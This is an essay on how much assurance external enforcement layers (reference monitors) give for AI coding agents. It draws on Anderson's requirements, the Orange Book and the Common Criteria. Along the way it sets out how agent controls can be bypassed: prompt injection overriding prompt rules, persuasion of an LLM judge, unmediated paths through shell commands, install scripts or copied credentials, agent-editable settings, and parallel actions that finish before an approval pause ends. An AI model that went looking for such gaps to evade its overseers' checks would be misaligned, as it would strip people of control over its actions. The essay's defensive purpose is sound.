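# Assurance levels for enforcement layers outside an AI model

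## What an enforcement layer must do to count as a reference monitor

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it act on files, programs, networks or accounts. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions and returns the results. A developer can therefore place a check outside the model that allows some actions and blocks others. This check can hold even when the model is mistaken or someone has manipulated it. The enforcement layer is the part of the system that decides whether an action may take effect.

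How much to rely on an enforcement layer depends on the evidence that it works. Security engineers use the term "assurance" for confidence justified by such evidence, and several evaluation schemes have divided it into assurance levels, which record what evidence about a control someone has produced and checked. For an agent, the evidence has to show that every action passes through the layer, that the agent cannot alter the layer, and that the layer is simple enough to analyse. A panel working for the US Air Force set out these requirements for operating systems in 1972 and called the underlying idea the reference monitor, a name still in use.

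### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The scaffold, which Bolin calls the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists a directory. The scaffold executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, possibly after hundreds of calls. The main product is often the code the agent has changed on disk.

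When judging an enforcement layer, an action has to mean any effect on something outside the model, whether or not the agent declares it as a tool call. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, points out that the model never touches the machine directly. It requests a tool, and the tool does the work, so the obvious place for a check is between the request and its execution. But a tool can start a program that keeps acting without further text from the model. For example, a script the agent wrote earlier may delete a thousand files while the scaffold receives only a single request to run it.

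The example used throughout is a coding agent that has a file tool for reading and editing files, a shell for running commands, a package installer for downloading and setting up other people's code, and credentials for one outside service, say the site that hosts the team's code. Its owner wants it to write only inside the project directory and to change nothing on the hosting site except one test repository. Those two rules are the policy, meaning the rules the enforcement layer uses to allow or deny an action.

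### The 1972 requirements

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, some of them writing their own programs, but no commercial operating system could keep them safely apart. In the panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the consultant James Anderson located the danger in the "malicious user", who already has a legitimate account and can run any program he likes. Existing defences kept outsiders out but did little about such a user. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson added that the term avoids a futile argument about motives, because a foreign spy and a disgruntled clerk pose the same technical problem. This reasoning applies rather well to AI agents. Nobody has to settle whether a model is hostile, confused or following instructions that a stranger planted in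 a web page, because the control has to stop the same action in each case.

Anderson's remedy was to check every reference that any program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and an entry such as "read" or "write" in each cell. The reference monitor is the idea of such a check. Anderson called the actual hardware and software a reference validation mechanism, though most later writers use "reference monitor" for both. The mechanism has to meet these conditions:

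1. It must be tamperproof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure.

A reference monitor must be tamperproof, so the agent must have no way to change the check's code, the policy it applies, or the settings that switch it on. This is easy to overlook with coding agents, because many keep those settings in a file and are built to edit files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, even for writes to certain protected paths, and the company recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. An administrator can disable the mode in managed settings, which other settings cannot override. Disabling it in a file that the agent can edit would offer much less protection.

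Anderson explained "always invoked" by pointing out that if the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to analyse. The second volume extends the requirement to the operating system itself. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the property its now usual name, complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They included access during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as an approval prompt with a "don't ask again" option does.

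The coding agent shows how hard this requirement is to meet. If the developer puts the rule about the project directory into the file tool, the shell and every program it starts can still reach the same files. The University of Vermont guide warns that a control on one route does not automatically cover another. Bolin describes a similar split in Codex CLI, where the sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) covers only the shell tool that comes with the product, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. The package installer is a bigger problem, because installing a package can run a stranger's script. Any route by which an action can take effect without a check is an unmediated path.

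Moving the check to a lower level of the system helps. Claude Code's sandbox works at the operating system level. According to Anthropic, this means its limits apply to every subprocess of a command, including package installers, and network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox.

Credentials are still a problem, because a copied access key works from any machine that can reach the service, and a check on the agent's own machine may never detect its use. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) addresses this by having a separate program, the broker, act for the agent. The service accepts changes only when they are made with the broker's credential.

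The enforcement layer must also be small, for a reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. A mistake that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not look for improper paths. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is only feasible when there is little to read. Anderson set a stricter standard in the second volume, where "small enough" amounts to being capable of proof.

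Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. As evidence that the system was open to tampering, Anderson mentioned only that a number of penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

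An agent developer can make the same retreat. If someone points out that the shell bypasses the file tool's check, the developer can answer that the whole scaffold is the enforcement layer. That may be true, but then someone has to analyse the whole scaffold.

The catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, still repeats these requirements almost word for word, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* page shows. According to the same page, the control is in none of the catalogue's baselines, which are the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

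### What the check depends on

Enforcing a security policy always depends on more than the monitor. If the operating system underneath it fails, or a tool that the monitor exempts misbehaves, the policy can break even though the monitor's own code is intact. All the components whose failure could break the policy are usually called the trusted computing base. The term comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which sorted computer systems into graded classes. The Department wanted the term to also cover systems whose checking mechanism was too large or too complex to fully meet Anderson's third requirement, and it warned that confidence gets harder to justify as the amount of code in the base grows.

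For the coding agent, the trusted computing base includes the enforcement layer, the operating system's kernel, the settings files, anything else that could switch the layer off, and any tool that the layer trusts to restrict its own actions. Ideally, it does not include the model. Keeping the model out is much of the appeal of an external control, because nobody currently knows how to analyse a large neural network completely, and such a design does not require that analysis.

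Anderson left some things outside the reference monitor idea. He assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protected the machine, and that the hardware worked. An agent's enforcement layer depends on the same assumptions, and the first is perhaps less safe than it was, because one agent may act for several people.

An enforcement layer fails closed if it blocks actions when it breaks or cannot decide, a further property that Anderson's list does not name. The idea descends from Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, the principle that access should require explicit permission. They argued that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse something legitimate, so a user soon complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that lists forbidden actions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

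### Rules in the prompt, and a second model as judge

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write a rule into its prompt, such as "stay in this directory" or "never touch the main repository". *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with Anderson's requirements and concludes that they meet none. Nothing invokes the rule when the agent acts, so it holds only if the model follows it. The rule arrives in the same input as web pages, file contents and tool results, and text in any of those can override it, which is how prompt injection works. The rule's effect also depends on a neural network, so there is no small mechanism to inspect.

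Prompt rules are useful, since a model that nearly always obeys them will do less damage than one without them. But the argument for relying on them depends on how the model behaves. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) contrasts the case for a guardrail, which is that the model is unlikely to obey a malicious instruction, with the case for a monitor, which is that the permitted actions are limited whatever the model does. The case for a guardrail rests on a measured rate, and someone has to measure it again for each new model and each more persistent attacker.

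A second model that reads each proposed action and approves or rejects it is a harder case. It sits outside the agent, and the scaffold can be written so that no tool call runs without a verdict. Ordinary code then ensures that the second model is invoked, at least for those calls. The second model can also fail closed. When Li and colleagues fed five kinds of broken reply, including empty answers and dropped connections, to the model-based monitors of Claude Code and Codex CLI, the action stayed blocked in all ten combinations.

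The judge's resistance to tampering is in doubt because the agent writes part of what the judge reads, even though it cannot rewrite the judge's weights. Both monitors received the text of the action under review, and the one in Codex CLI also received tool output and the agent's justification. Li and colleagues did not try to persuade either monitor to approve something harmful, so their doubt rests on the design, not on a demonstrated failure.

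Persuading a judge looks more like tampering than like exploiting a poor policy, though in both cases the check has decided wrongly. When the coding agent proposes a write, a conventional monitor compares the path with a list, and no choice of path changes the list. A language model takes in its rules and the material it judges as one stream of text, with no firm separation between them, so the material can alter the rule that the model in effect applies. The judge also cannot be small in Anderson's sense. Li and colleagues give only partial credit for verifiability to any monitor whose correctness depends on a model, and even that seems generous if the standard is a complete analysis.

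A judge can still be useful for decisions that are hard to reduce to exact rules, provided a simpler mechanism limits what it can approve. Most of the assurance then comes from the simpler mechanism.

### Whether the check happens, and whether it decides rightly

Suppose the coding agent's enforcement layer meets all of Anderson's requirements, and the agent pushes a change that deletes half of the tests in the test repository. The layer checks the push against the policy and lets it through, which is correct behavior for a reference monitor because the policy allows pushes to that repository.

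Suppose instead that the policy matches exactly what the owner wants, but a package's install script writes outside the project directory by a route the layer does not cover. Closing that route would fix this failure, but preventing the deletion of the tests would still require better rules.

The concept of a reference monitor separates enforcing a policy from choosing the right one. A reference monitor takes its policy as a parameter, as *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) puts it, and the concept does not settle which approvals or evidence should govern an AI-generated transaction. The Department of Defense likewise held that "secure" has meaning only relative to the enforcement of some specific policy. People easily confuse a failure of enforcement with a flaw in the policy, partly because "the control failed" describes both.

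*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports a small measured example. With a deterministic monitor in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weights model, and 12 of 156 succeeded against the larger Qwen2.5-7B. All 14 successes came from a single task, in which the attack falsified content while staying within the permitted actions. The success rate depended on how readily the model complied, but the set of attacks that could pass the monitor was the same for both models. The monitor guaranteed that this set would not change with the model, and that guarantee held even though some attacks in the set caused harm.

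Writing a better policy is often hard for reasons unrelated to bypasses. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor at the boundary between an agent and its host. It starts from the problem that authorisation can depend on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that must allow or refuse each action immediately will therefore either block legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* proposes holding back the action's effect and deciding later.

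The position of a check also limits the rules it can apply. The built-in proxy in Claude Code's sandbox decides based on the hostname a program requests. It can restrict the coding agent to one site, but it can't distinguish the test repository from the others on that site. The owner's second rule therefore needs a check elsewhere, probably at the service.

### Features, assurance and the burden of "every"

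The Department of Defense split its criteria into requirements for features and requirements for assurance. A sandbox or an approval prompt is a feature, and a buyer can see whether a product has one. Assurance is the reason to believe that the feature works as its maker claims. Two agents may list the same controls but deserve very different degrees of confidence, because someone has examined the design of only one of them and tried to break it. The Department wanted a convincing argument, not necessarily a formal one, that the trusted computing base of every system under evaluation was tamperproof and always invoked.

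Recent designs for agents tend to leave that argument to someone else. The monitor in *Kairos* receives every event in both directions, but the paper assumes that it is tamperproof and small. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assumes in its threat model that the attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor or modify its policy. *From Intent to Execution Grant* lists complete mediation and the absence of other execution paths among its deployment assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and it relies on isolation to ensure this. These choices are legitimate, since a threat model has to stop somewhere, but whoever deploys such a design still has to check whether the assumptions hold on the machine in question.

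A claim of complete mediation covers every path by which the agent could produce an effect, including paths nobody has thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one has to show that one has anticipated every possible threat. Anderson similarly wrote that when a team hired by the military to attack its systems fails to get into one, the security of that system is unknown. A single install script that writes outside the project directory without a check would refute the claim that the coding agent's enforcement layer checks every write, even if the layer had already blocked ten thousand writes.

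## Graded evaluation of computer systems and what became of it

Buyers can rarely check security claims themselves, and for about fifteen years the US government tried to do it for them. The Orange Book, which the Department of Defense published in 1983 and reissued as a formal standard in 1985, graded operating systems by their security features and by how much evidence there was that those features worked. Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the military had paid contractors to build secure systems until the late 1970s, when it switched to setting criteria for ordinary commercial products. A centre inside the National Security Agency, later named the National Computer Security Center, evaluated products for free and published the ratings so that procurement officers could buy from a list.

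Steven Lipner reviewed the criteria in draft and managed a project at the computer maker Digital Equipment that aimed for the highest class. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* is an account by Marvin Schaefer, who was the Center's chief scientist and helped write the criteria. They agree about most of what went wrong but disagree about whether the idea was sound.

### The classes from D to A1

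The seven classes are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Each class from C1 upwards keeps the requirements of the one below and adds to them. D is for systems that were evaluated but failed to reach a higher class.

A C1 system requires users to log in and lets them decide who else may use their files. The developer has to supply little evidence, only its test plan and results and a short account of its approach to protection. Testers then confirm that the mechanisms work as documented and have no obvious bypass. The Department of Defense expected C1 users to be colleagues working together on data of equal sensitivity. C2 mostly adds features, such as a log that ties each action to a person and a guarantee that newly allocated storage holds nothing from its previous user.

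B1 introduces mandatory access control. The system labels files and running programs with levels such as "secret", and it applies rules that users cannot waive. A program may not read a file above its own level or write to one below it. Without the write rule, a malicious program that a cleared user ran by mistake could copy secrets to a less protected file. For evidence, the developer now has to state the security policy as a model, at least informally. A team that thoroughly understands the implementation then analyses the design documents, source code and object code, and the developer has to remove or neutralise every flaw the team finds.

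Much of the new evidence required at B2 concerns structure. The policy model must now be mathematical and proven consistent with its axioms. The developer also writes a descriptive top-level specification, a complete account in ordinary language of how the trusted computing base behaves at its interface, including its error messages. The code must consist of largely independent modules, with the security-critical parts separate from the rest, and the developer must be able to show that each new version contains only the intended changes.

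B2 also requires a search for covert channels, which are ways of passing information through something not meant to carry it. For example, a program that can read secrets might repeatedly fill and empty part of a disk while a program at a lower security level watches how much space is free. B2 covers channels like this one that use storage, and B3 adds those that use timing. The developer has to estimate how fast each channel could leak. The Department of Defense considered 100 bits per second high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and less than one bit per second acceptable in most settings.

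Class B3 requires systems to be simple by design. The developer has to keep everything inessential out of the trusted computing base and argue convincingly that the specification agrees with the policy model. Testers must find no design flaws and no more than a few implementation mistakes, all correctable. The system must also be able to recover from a crash without losing its protection.

A1 adds no architectural features or policy rules to B3. Its main addition is a formal top-level specification, which describes the interface in mathematical language. The developer shows that this specification agrees with the policy model, using formal techniques wherever tools exist, and then maps it to the source code by informal means. Customers also need a way to confirm that the copy they receive matches the master copy. So even the highest class did not require anyone to prove the code correct.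 Early drafts had a class A2 that did, but the Center dropped it because nobody could yet meet it. (The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, published a proof of that kind in 2009.)

Higher divisions required more hands-on testing. For a C system, two testers had to devise at least five attacks of their own and spend at least twenty hours at the machine. For an A system, three testers had to devise at least twenty-five attacks and spend fifty hours each, over three to six months. Fifty hours is not much time to find an unknown route around an operating system. The Department of Defense conceded that no test of such a complex system could be exhaustive, and it relied more on design analysis at the upper classes.

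### Where the reference monitor comes in

Every candidate had to argue that its trusted computing base was always invoked, but below B2 that base needed to control only "a defined subset" of the system's programs and files. A product could therefore earn a C2 or B1 rating while some objects went unchecked. B2 closed this gap for the mandatory rules by extending them to every resource that an outside program could reach, directly or indirectly. It also required a written explanation of why nobody could bypass the monitor. B3 was the first level at which a system had to satisfy all of Anderson's requirements, including that it be small enough to analyse.

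Anderson had asked for something small, but the criteria require "sufficiently simple organization and complexity." Schaefer explains that experience had taught the field not to confuse small with simple. Some companies had limited the length of each module, and their programmers responded by cutting long routines into pieces that called one another, which made the code harder to follow.

The coding agent from the previous section would do poorly on this scale if its only control were a permission check in the file tool. The check covers a defined subset of the ways to write a file, which might be acceptable at C1 but not at B2. A sandbox at the operating system level covers far more, but most agent sandboxes are additions to a general-purpose operating system. The Department of Defense limited systems "to which security enforcement mechanisms have been added, rather than built-in" to the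 lower classes, because the trusted computing base of such a system extends over most of it, which is too much code to analyse. By that 1985 reasoning, most agent sandboxes would stay in the lower classes however many attacks they had survived.

Systems designed for the highest rating, A1, could still be large. The Logical Coprocessing Kernel, or LOCK, was a government-funded attempt to meet or exceed A1. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) counted 115,887 lines of code in LOCK's trusted computing base, of which fewer than 1,000 ran with the processor's full privileges.

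### How many systems reached the high classes

The Center's staff expected vendors to start at C2, move on to B1, which they called "mandatory access control training wheels", and then do the interesting work at B2 and above. Few vendors got as far as B2. Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 completed evaluations, including repeat evaluations of new versions and a few databases and network components. One was at C1, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1, six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1. The full reference-monitor requirements applied only at B3 and A1, which together account for nine evaluations, about 12% of the total.

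By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher: Multics, a time-sharing system that began as a research project at MIT, and SCOMP, a secure minicomputer from Honeywell. That year Digital Equipment cancelled its own candidate for A1, a security kernel for its VAX computers, because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a version of the Xenix operating system to the B2 standard and then gave it away to a security consultancy. Schaefer recalls other vendors that ended projects because the evaluation took so long that the hardware became obsolete.

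LOCK also ended without a rating, but it left unusually good records of the labour that high assurance takes. Government contract rules required the developers to log their hours by task, and Smith used the logs to separate the assurance work from the rest. The project cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992. Ordinary development of the trusted computing base took 64,448 hours. Writing the formal specifications, proving that they agreed with the policy and comparing them with the code took another 37,581 hours, an increase of 58%. The rest of the system needed much less extra work, or none, so all the high-assurance tasks together added 26% to the labour on the whole system.

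These figures are lower than the reputation of formal methods would suggest. A developer that wanted strong evidence about a small enforcement layer might reasonably pay 50 percent more for that layer. But the figures exclude the cost of the evaluation itself, which LOCK's developer, Secure Computing, was unwilling to take on. The company was new and struggling, and it could not predict how many revisions the evaluators would demand. It gave its specifications and analyses directly to customers, who used them along with independent testing to decide whether to approve the system for use. The customers thus had much of the evidence that A1 required but no grade, which seems better than having a grade without the evidence.

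According to the same records, the formal work found 68% of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. When the developers turned LOCK into a product, a guard for military email, they tracked flaws of every kind, and only 14% were of a type that formal assurance could detect. The specifications covered secrecy rules but not matters such as performance and availability, so no proof could reveal faults in those areas. An enforcement layer for an agent would probably show a similar split. A proof that the layer never permits a forbidden write would not reveal that it hangs under load, and someone will eventually switch off a layer that hangs often.

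### Evaluations slower than the products

The criteria seemed precise to the people who wrote them, most of whom had worked together for years. The evaluators were often recent graduates who had not been part of the writers' discussions, and they had to apply phrases such as "named objects" to real products. Evaluators and vendors argued over points such as whether a channel between two running programs counted as an object that needed access control, and whether the log had to cover the operators in the machine room, who could remove the tapes. The online forum where they argued collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988, which Lipner quotes, defines "security relevant" as whatever the evaluation community feels may be relevant to security.

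The Center treated its answers as case law, so each one went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision. Schaefer says this took anywhere from weeks to years. Meanwhile the vendor might be waiting to settle a basic design decision, and the evaluators could not safely advise it because a later ruling might contradict them. The rulings were supposed to clarify requirements but also tended to add new ones, which people at the Center called "criteria creep". By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents even for C2 products, for which the criteria required very little. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators. Programmers did not work from them, so they were weak evidence of how the product was built.

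Some evaluations took years. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Even for ordinary products, the certified version was typically several maintenance releases behind the version on sale. The Center eventually set up a programme that let vendors of products in the lower classes carry a rating forward to new releases without full re-evaluation. While Schaefer was there, the staff never agreed on how to do this at B2 or above. The difficulty is that evidence from close analysis of a particular design may no longer hold once the design changes.

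Agent scaffolds make this problem worse. A coding agent's scaffold may change several times a week, and each release can add a new tool or a new way to start a program. Even a three-month evaluation would describe software that hardly anyone still runs. LOCK's designers had a partial answer. They put what users thought of as the operating system, a full version of Unix, outside the trusted computing base, where it could change without new high-assurance work. A separate processor made the access decisions. An agent developer could likewise keep the enforcement layer separate from the scaffold and change it rarely. That works only if the layer would still catch whatever a new tool does. A new tool that comes with its own credential for an outside service creates a path that the old analysis didn't cover, even though the enforcement layer hasn't changed.

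### What the certificate covered

The Center evaluated a product without regard to where anyone would use it. The Department of Defense stressed that a rating did not approve a system for any particular purpose. That decision belonged to the organisation running it, which had to look at its own users, data and premises, and the Center published separate guidance in 1985 on which class suited which degree of risk. A rating also assumed that the security features were switched on. Schaefer describes how this affected RACF, an IBM add-on that the criteria's authors had used as their model of a C2 product. IBM's customers wanted to be able to turn off the audit log to make their machines faster, and by his account this is why RACF received only a C1 rating, the only one the Center ever gave. (Lipner remembers the discussion differently, and attributes the result to RACF's failure to clear old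 data from reused storage.)

Coding agents have many more such settings. A user can switch off approval prompts, permit more websites or exempt a troublesome command from the sandbox. A certificate for the default configuration would be of little use to someone who has made all these changes. People who rely on an agent for long unattended tasks have the most reason to make them.

A system's grade also depended on where the evaluators drew its boundary. KVM/370 divided an IBM mainframe into virtual machines and kept them strictly apart. Its architecture and formal verification met the standard for A1. But several people could share one virtual machine, and the kernel could not detect which of them opened which file inside it. It therefore failed a requirement that began at C1, and Schaefer says it would have received a D. He gives this as an example of the criteria producing a bad result.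 The evaluators wanted to allow only one human user per virtual machine. That seems reasonable, because a monitor cannot enforce a rule about events it does not detect.

A container around the coding agent has much the same limitation as KVM/370. However well it isolates the agent, it may be unable to tell one repository from another, like the sandbox proxy described earlier. In that case, even a deserved high grade would give the owner no assurance about the second of the two rules. Schaefer similarly points out that A1's extra assurance protected only the boundaries between levels of secrecy, so a malicious program could still copy one person's files to another user at the same level.

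The Orange Book's policy was also narrow. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticised it for concentrating on preventing disclosure, with too little attention to unauthorised changes and little coverage of networks. These priorities are wrong for most uses of a coding agent, because its owner worries at least as much about what it might delete or overwrite as about what it might reveal, and nearly everything it does involves a network.

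### Buyers who would not pay

Lipner attributes the shortage of products at B2 and above largely to a lack of customers. The Center had assumed that businesses would want mandatory access control once they could buy it, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not. Even the military had trouble with it. When the Naval Research Laboratory studied a message system that followed the standard secrecy model, users found the system almost unworkable. Designers could make such systems usable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the guarantee the model was supposed to give.

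The ratings also had some odd effects on procurement. Once Multics had a B2 rating, the Air Force tried to specify B2 for a purchase. The procurement officer found that no other product could qualify in time and rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. Other buyers insisted on A1 for systems that needed only B1 because all their users held clearances for nearly all the data. At least one buyer asked for A2, which did not exist. Schaefer adds that he and his colleagues could not persuade the Center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on the Center's list.

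Demand did appear when the government required evaluated systems. A 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the number of evaluations rose sharply. But most vendors could reach C2 with the operating systems they already sold, so the policy created a market for the certificate and did little to improve assurance. A rule that AI agents may run only behind an "evaluated" sandbox could easily have the same effect if it required only a level that current products already meet.

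Without such a rule, an agent developer has little commercial reason to go further, since buyers compare the features they can see.

### The Common Criteria

The Center accepted only American vendors, so other governments set up their own schemes, and a company that sold internationally might have to be evaluated twice. In 1999 the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both the Orange Book and its main European counterpart. Under the Common Criteria, a document called the security target describes what the product is supposed to do and against which threats, often following a standard set of requirements for that type of product, known as a protection profile. The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, separately indicates how much evidence there is that the product does it. The Orange Book had tied these two things together.

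| Level | Official name | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests of the product against a description of its functions, and a check for publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design, the developer's own test results, and an argument that the security functions resist tampering and bypass |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Wider test coverage and controls on the development environment |
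| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A design at the level of modules, and access to the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a restricted notation with defined meanings, and well-structured code |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A formal policy model, code of minimal complexity, and resistance to highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification and high-level design, with proof that they correspond |

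Anderson's requirements appear across these levels in an order similar to the Orange Book's. An argument that the product resists tampering and bypass is required from EAL2, and simplicity only near the top. Since the level measures only evidence, a product with one small function can reach EAL7, which the Orange Book's bundled classes would not have allowed. This suits agents rather well, because a developer could seek a high level for a component that only keeps writes inside one directory. The drawback is that the level means little to a buyer who has not read the security target. Two products at EAL4 may have been evaluated against quite different security claims, and the target may exclude the attacks the buyer is worried about.

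Governments that have signed the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates only up to a set level, which was EAL4 before 2014. Since a revision that year, members have had to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the evaluation follows a protection profile that an international group has agreed on. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves for certain products, such as smart cards. A vendor whose product reaches EAL6 therefore has no general guarantee that other countries will recognise the additional work.

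The retreat reflected disappointment with the evaluations. Lipner reports that the early ones, like those under the Orange Book, involved piles of design documents and frequent disputes over interpretation. Meanwhile, independent researchers had begun to publish flaws in commercial software, and certified products fared no better under attack than uncertified ones. The member countries eventually decided that the detailed examinations had brought no benefit. They moved to narrow statements of what a product's security features should do, with specified tests of those features. In 2014 the American scheme announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

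This finding is strong evidence against evaluating a large commercial system by reading about its design. It is much weaker evidence about B3, A1 or their later equivalents, because so few products reached those levels. Testing specific features, the approach that replaced such evaluation, also has a clear limitation when the goal is complete mediation. A test shows that a feature works when something invokes it, but an agent that finds an unmediated path bypasses the feature entirely.

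### Whether the idea was sound

Schaefer accepts much of the blame for how the scheme worked in practice. He and his co-authors wrote ambiguous requirements, treated the glossary as an afterthought and never asked an experienced procurement officer to review the wording. They also failed to say that some requirements mattered more than others, though doing so might have spared a system like KVM/370. After 1983 the Center's management would not reopen the text, for fear of delaying its adoption as a standard. Schaefer ended up defending criteria he knew were flawed.

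Schaefer still defends the small number of fixed classes. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, had argued for them on the grounds that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot be expected to compare technical designs. An ordered list lets them ask for "B2 or better" and get something meaningful. Schaefer thinks the Common Criteria lost this advantage, because anyone dissatisfied with the existing profiles can write another, and even sophisticated customers then struggle to compare the results. He also points out that, without the high classes, the market produced operating systems with millions of lines of highly privileged code and a steady stream of urgent patches. Vendors had been unwilling to build trusted systems without a published standard, so he thinks something like the Orange Book had to exist.

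Lipner concludes that the scheme probably did more harm than good. It drew researchers and vendors into mandatory access control, formal models of it and documentation that served no one outside the scheme, and the government was never a large enough customer to change how companies built their products. He gives the scheme some credit for the spread of C2 features such as access controls and audit logs, which are now common, though he doubts anyone can say whether vendors would have added them anyway.

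Much of Lipner's case concerns the policy that the Orange Book imposed and the lack of a market for systems built to it. Neither objection applies to the practice of asking for stronger evidence as the stakes rise. Digital Equipment needed thousands of customers to want an A1 system, but an AI company that builds an enforcement layer for its own agents is its own customer and bears part of the loss if the layer fails. It would not have to wait for a market before paying for the kind of analysis that LOCK's developers did. It would still have to persuade outsiders, who bear the rest of the loss and would have only the company's word for how careful the analysis was.

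## Design analysis: arguing that no path avoids the monitor

An AI company that wants to study its enforcement layer as closely as LOCK's developers studied theirs can start with the design. The usual method is to list all the paths by which the agent could affect something outside the model and show that the monitor sits on each one. Checking the listed paths is often routine, but completing the list is harder because nobody analyses a path that was left off.

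### Counting the paths

Under the Linux Security Modules framework, the Linux kernel calls a security check, or hook, before sensitive operations. Programmers placed the hooks by hand, so a forgotten one leaves a path with no check. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) describes earlier work that searched for such gaps automatically. A compiler plugin extracted the possible orders of execution inside the kernel's functions. The analysis then looked for any feasible path that leads from a system call (a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file) to a flow of information without passing through a hook.

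An analysis like this covers routes that no program has ever taken, but it needs a definition of which operations should have a check. *ACMiner* (2019), which presents a tool for finding permission checks in Android, describes the lack of ground truth about this as a general problem. Researchers have commonly looked for inconsistencies instead. If nine functions check permission before deleting a record and a tenth does not, the omission is probably a mistake. This method cannot detect the problem if all ten functions omit the check.

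*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) reports such a count for an experimental operating system whose kernel checks each tool call an AI agent makes. An early version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system went through the check. Son withdrew that claim after a rebuilt count found 59 paths, of which 43 went through the check. Son judged that another ten needed no check because they only looked up descriptive information or touched no protected resource. The last six reached protected resources, and Son has left them open until a later version.

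The revised result is less impressive but much better evidence, because a reader can dispute any of the 59 entries, including the ten exemptions, and can see how many gaps remain. The count still depends on where Son drew the boundary. It also depends on the software isolating the agent being correct, and it excludes flaws in the kernel. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, which probably makes it larger than the part of GCOS that Anderson found too large to analyse.

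### Where a monitor can sit

The length of the list depends heavily on where the monitor is placed. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for systems that check agents' actions, compares four architectures.

A check inside the agent framework, which Errico calls SDK instrumentation, intercepts tool calls. It can read the user's request, the conversation so far and any reasons the model gave for a call. But it covers only the calls that pass through code connected to it, so it may miss calls to a tool that a developer adds later. Son adds that a check running as a library in the agent's own process has no more privilege than the agent, so code that the agent runs in that process can undo it.

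Timing is another weakness of controls inside a framework. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back only the branch of work that had asked for approval. Another action the agent had started in parallel could finish before the person answered, too late for a rejection to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models on unmodified frameworks. In more natural benchmark tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not appear.

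A protocol gateway is a separate program that stands between the agent and its tools. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing and calling tools, so one gateway can check calls to all of them. If the gateway stops working, the calls fail, so it fails closed. According to Errico, a gateway misses direct web requests, raw database connections, local file access and shell commands. These make up most of a coding agent's work. A tool's name also may not show what will run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious add-on can replace a helper program that a trusted tool relies on, and the runtime then no longer controls what the tool does.

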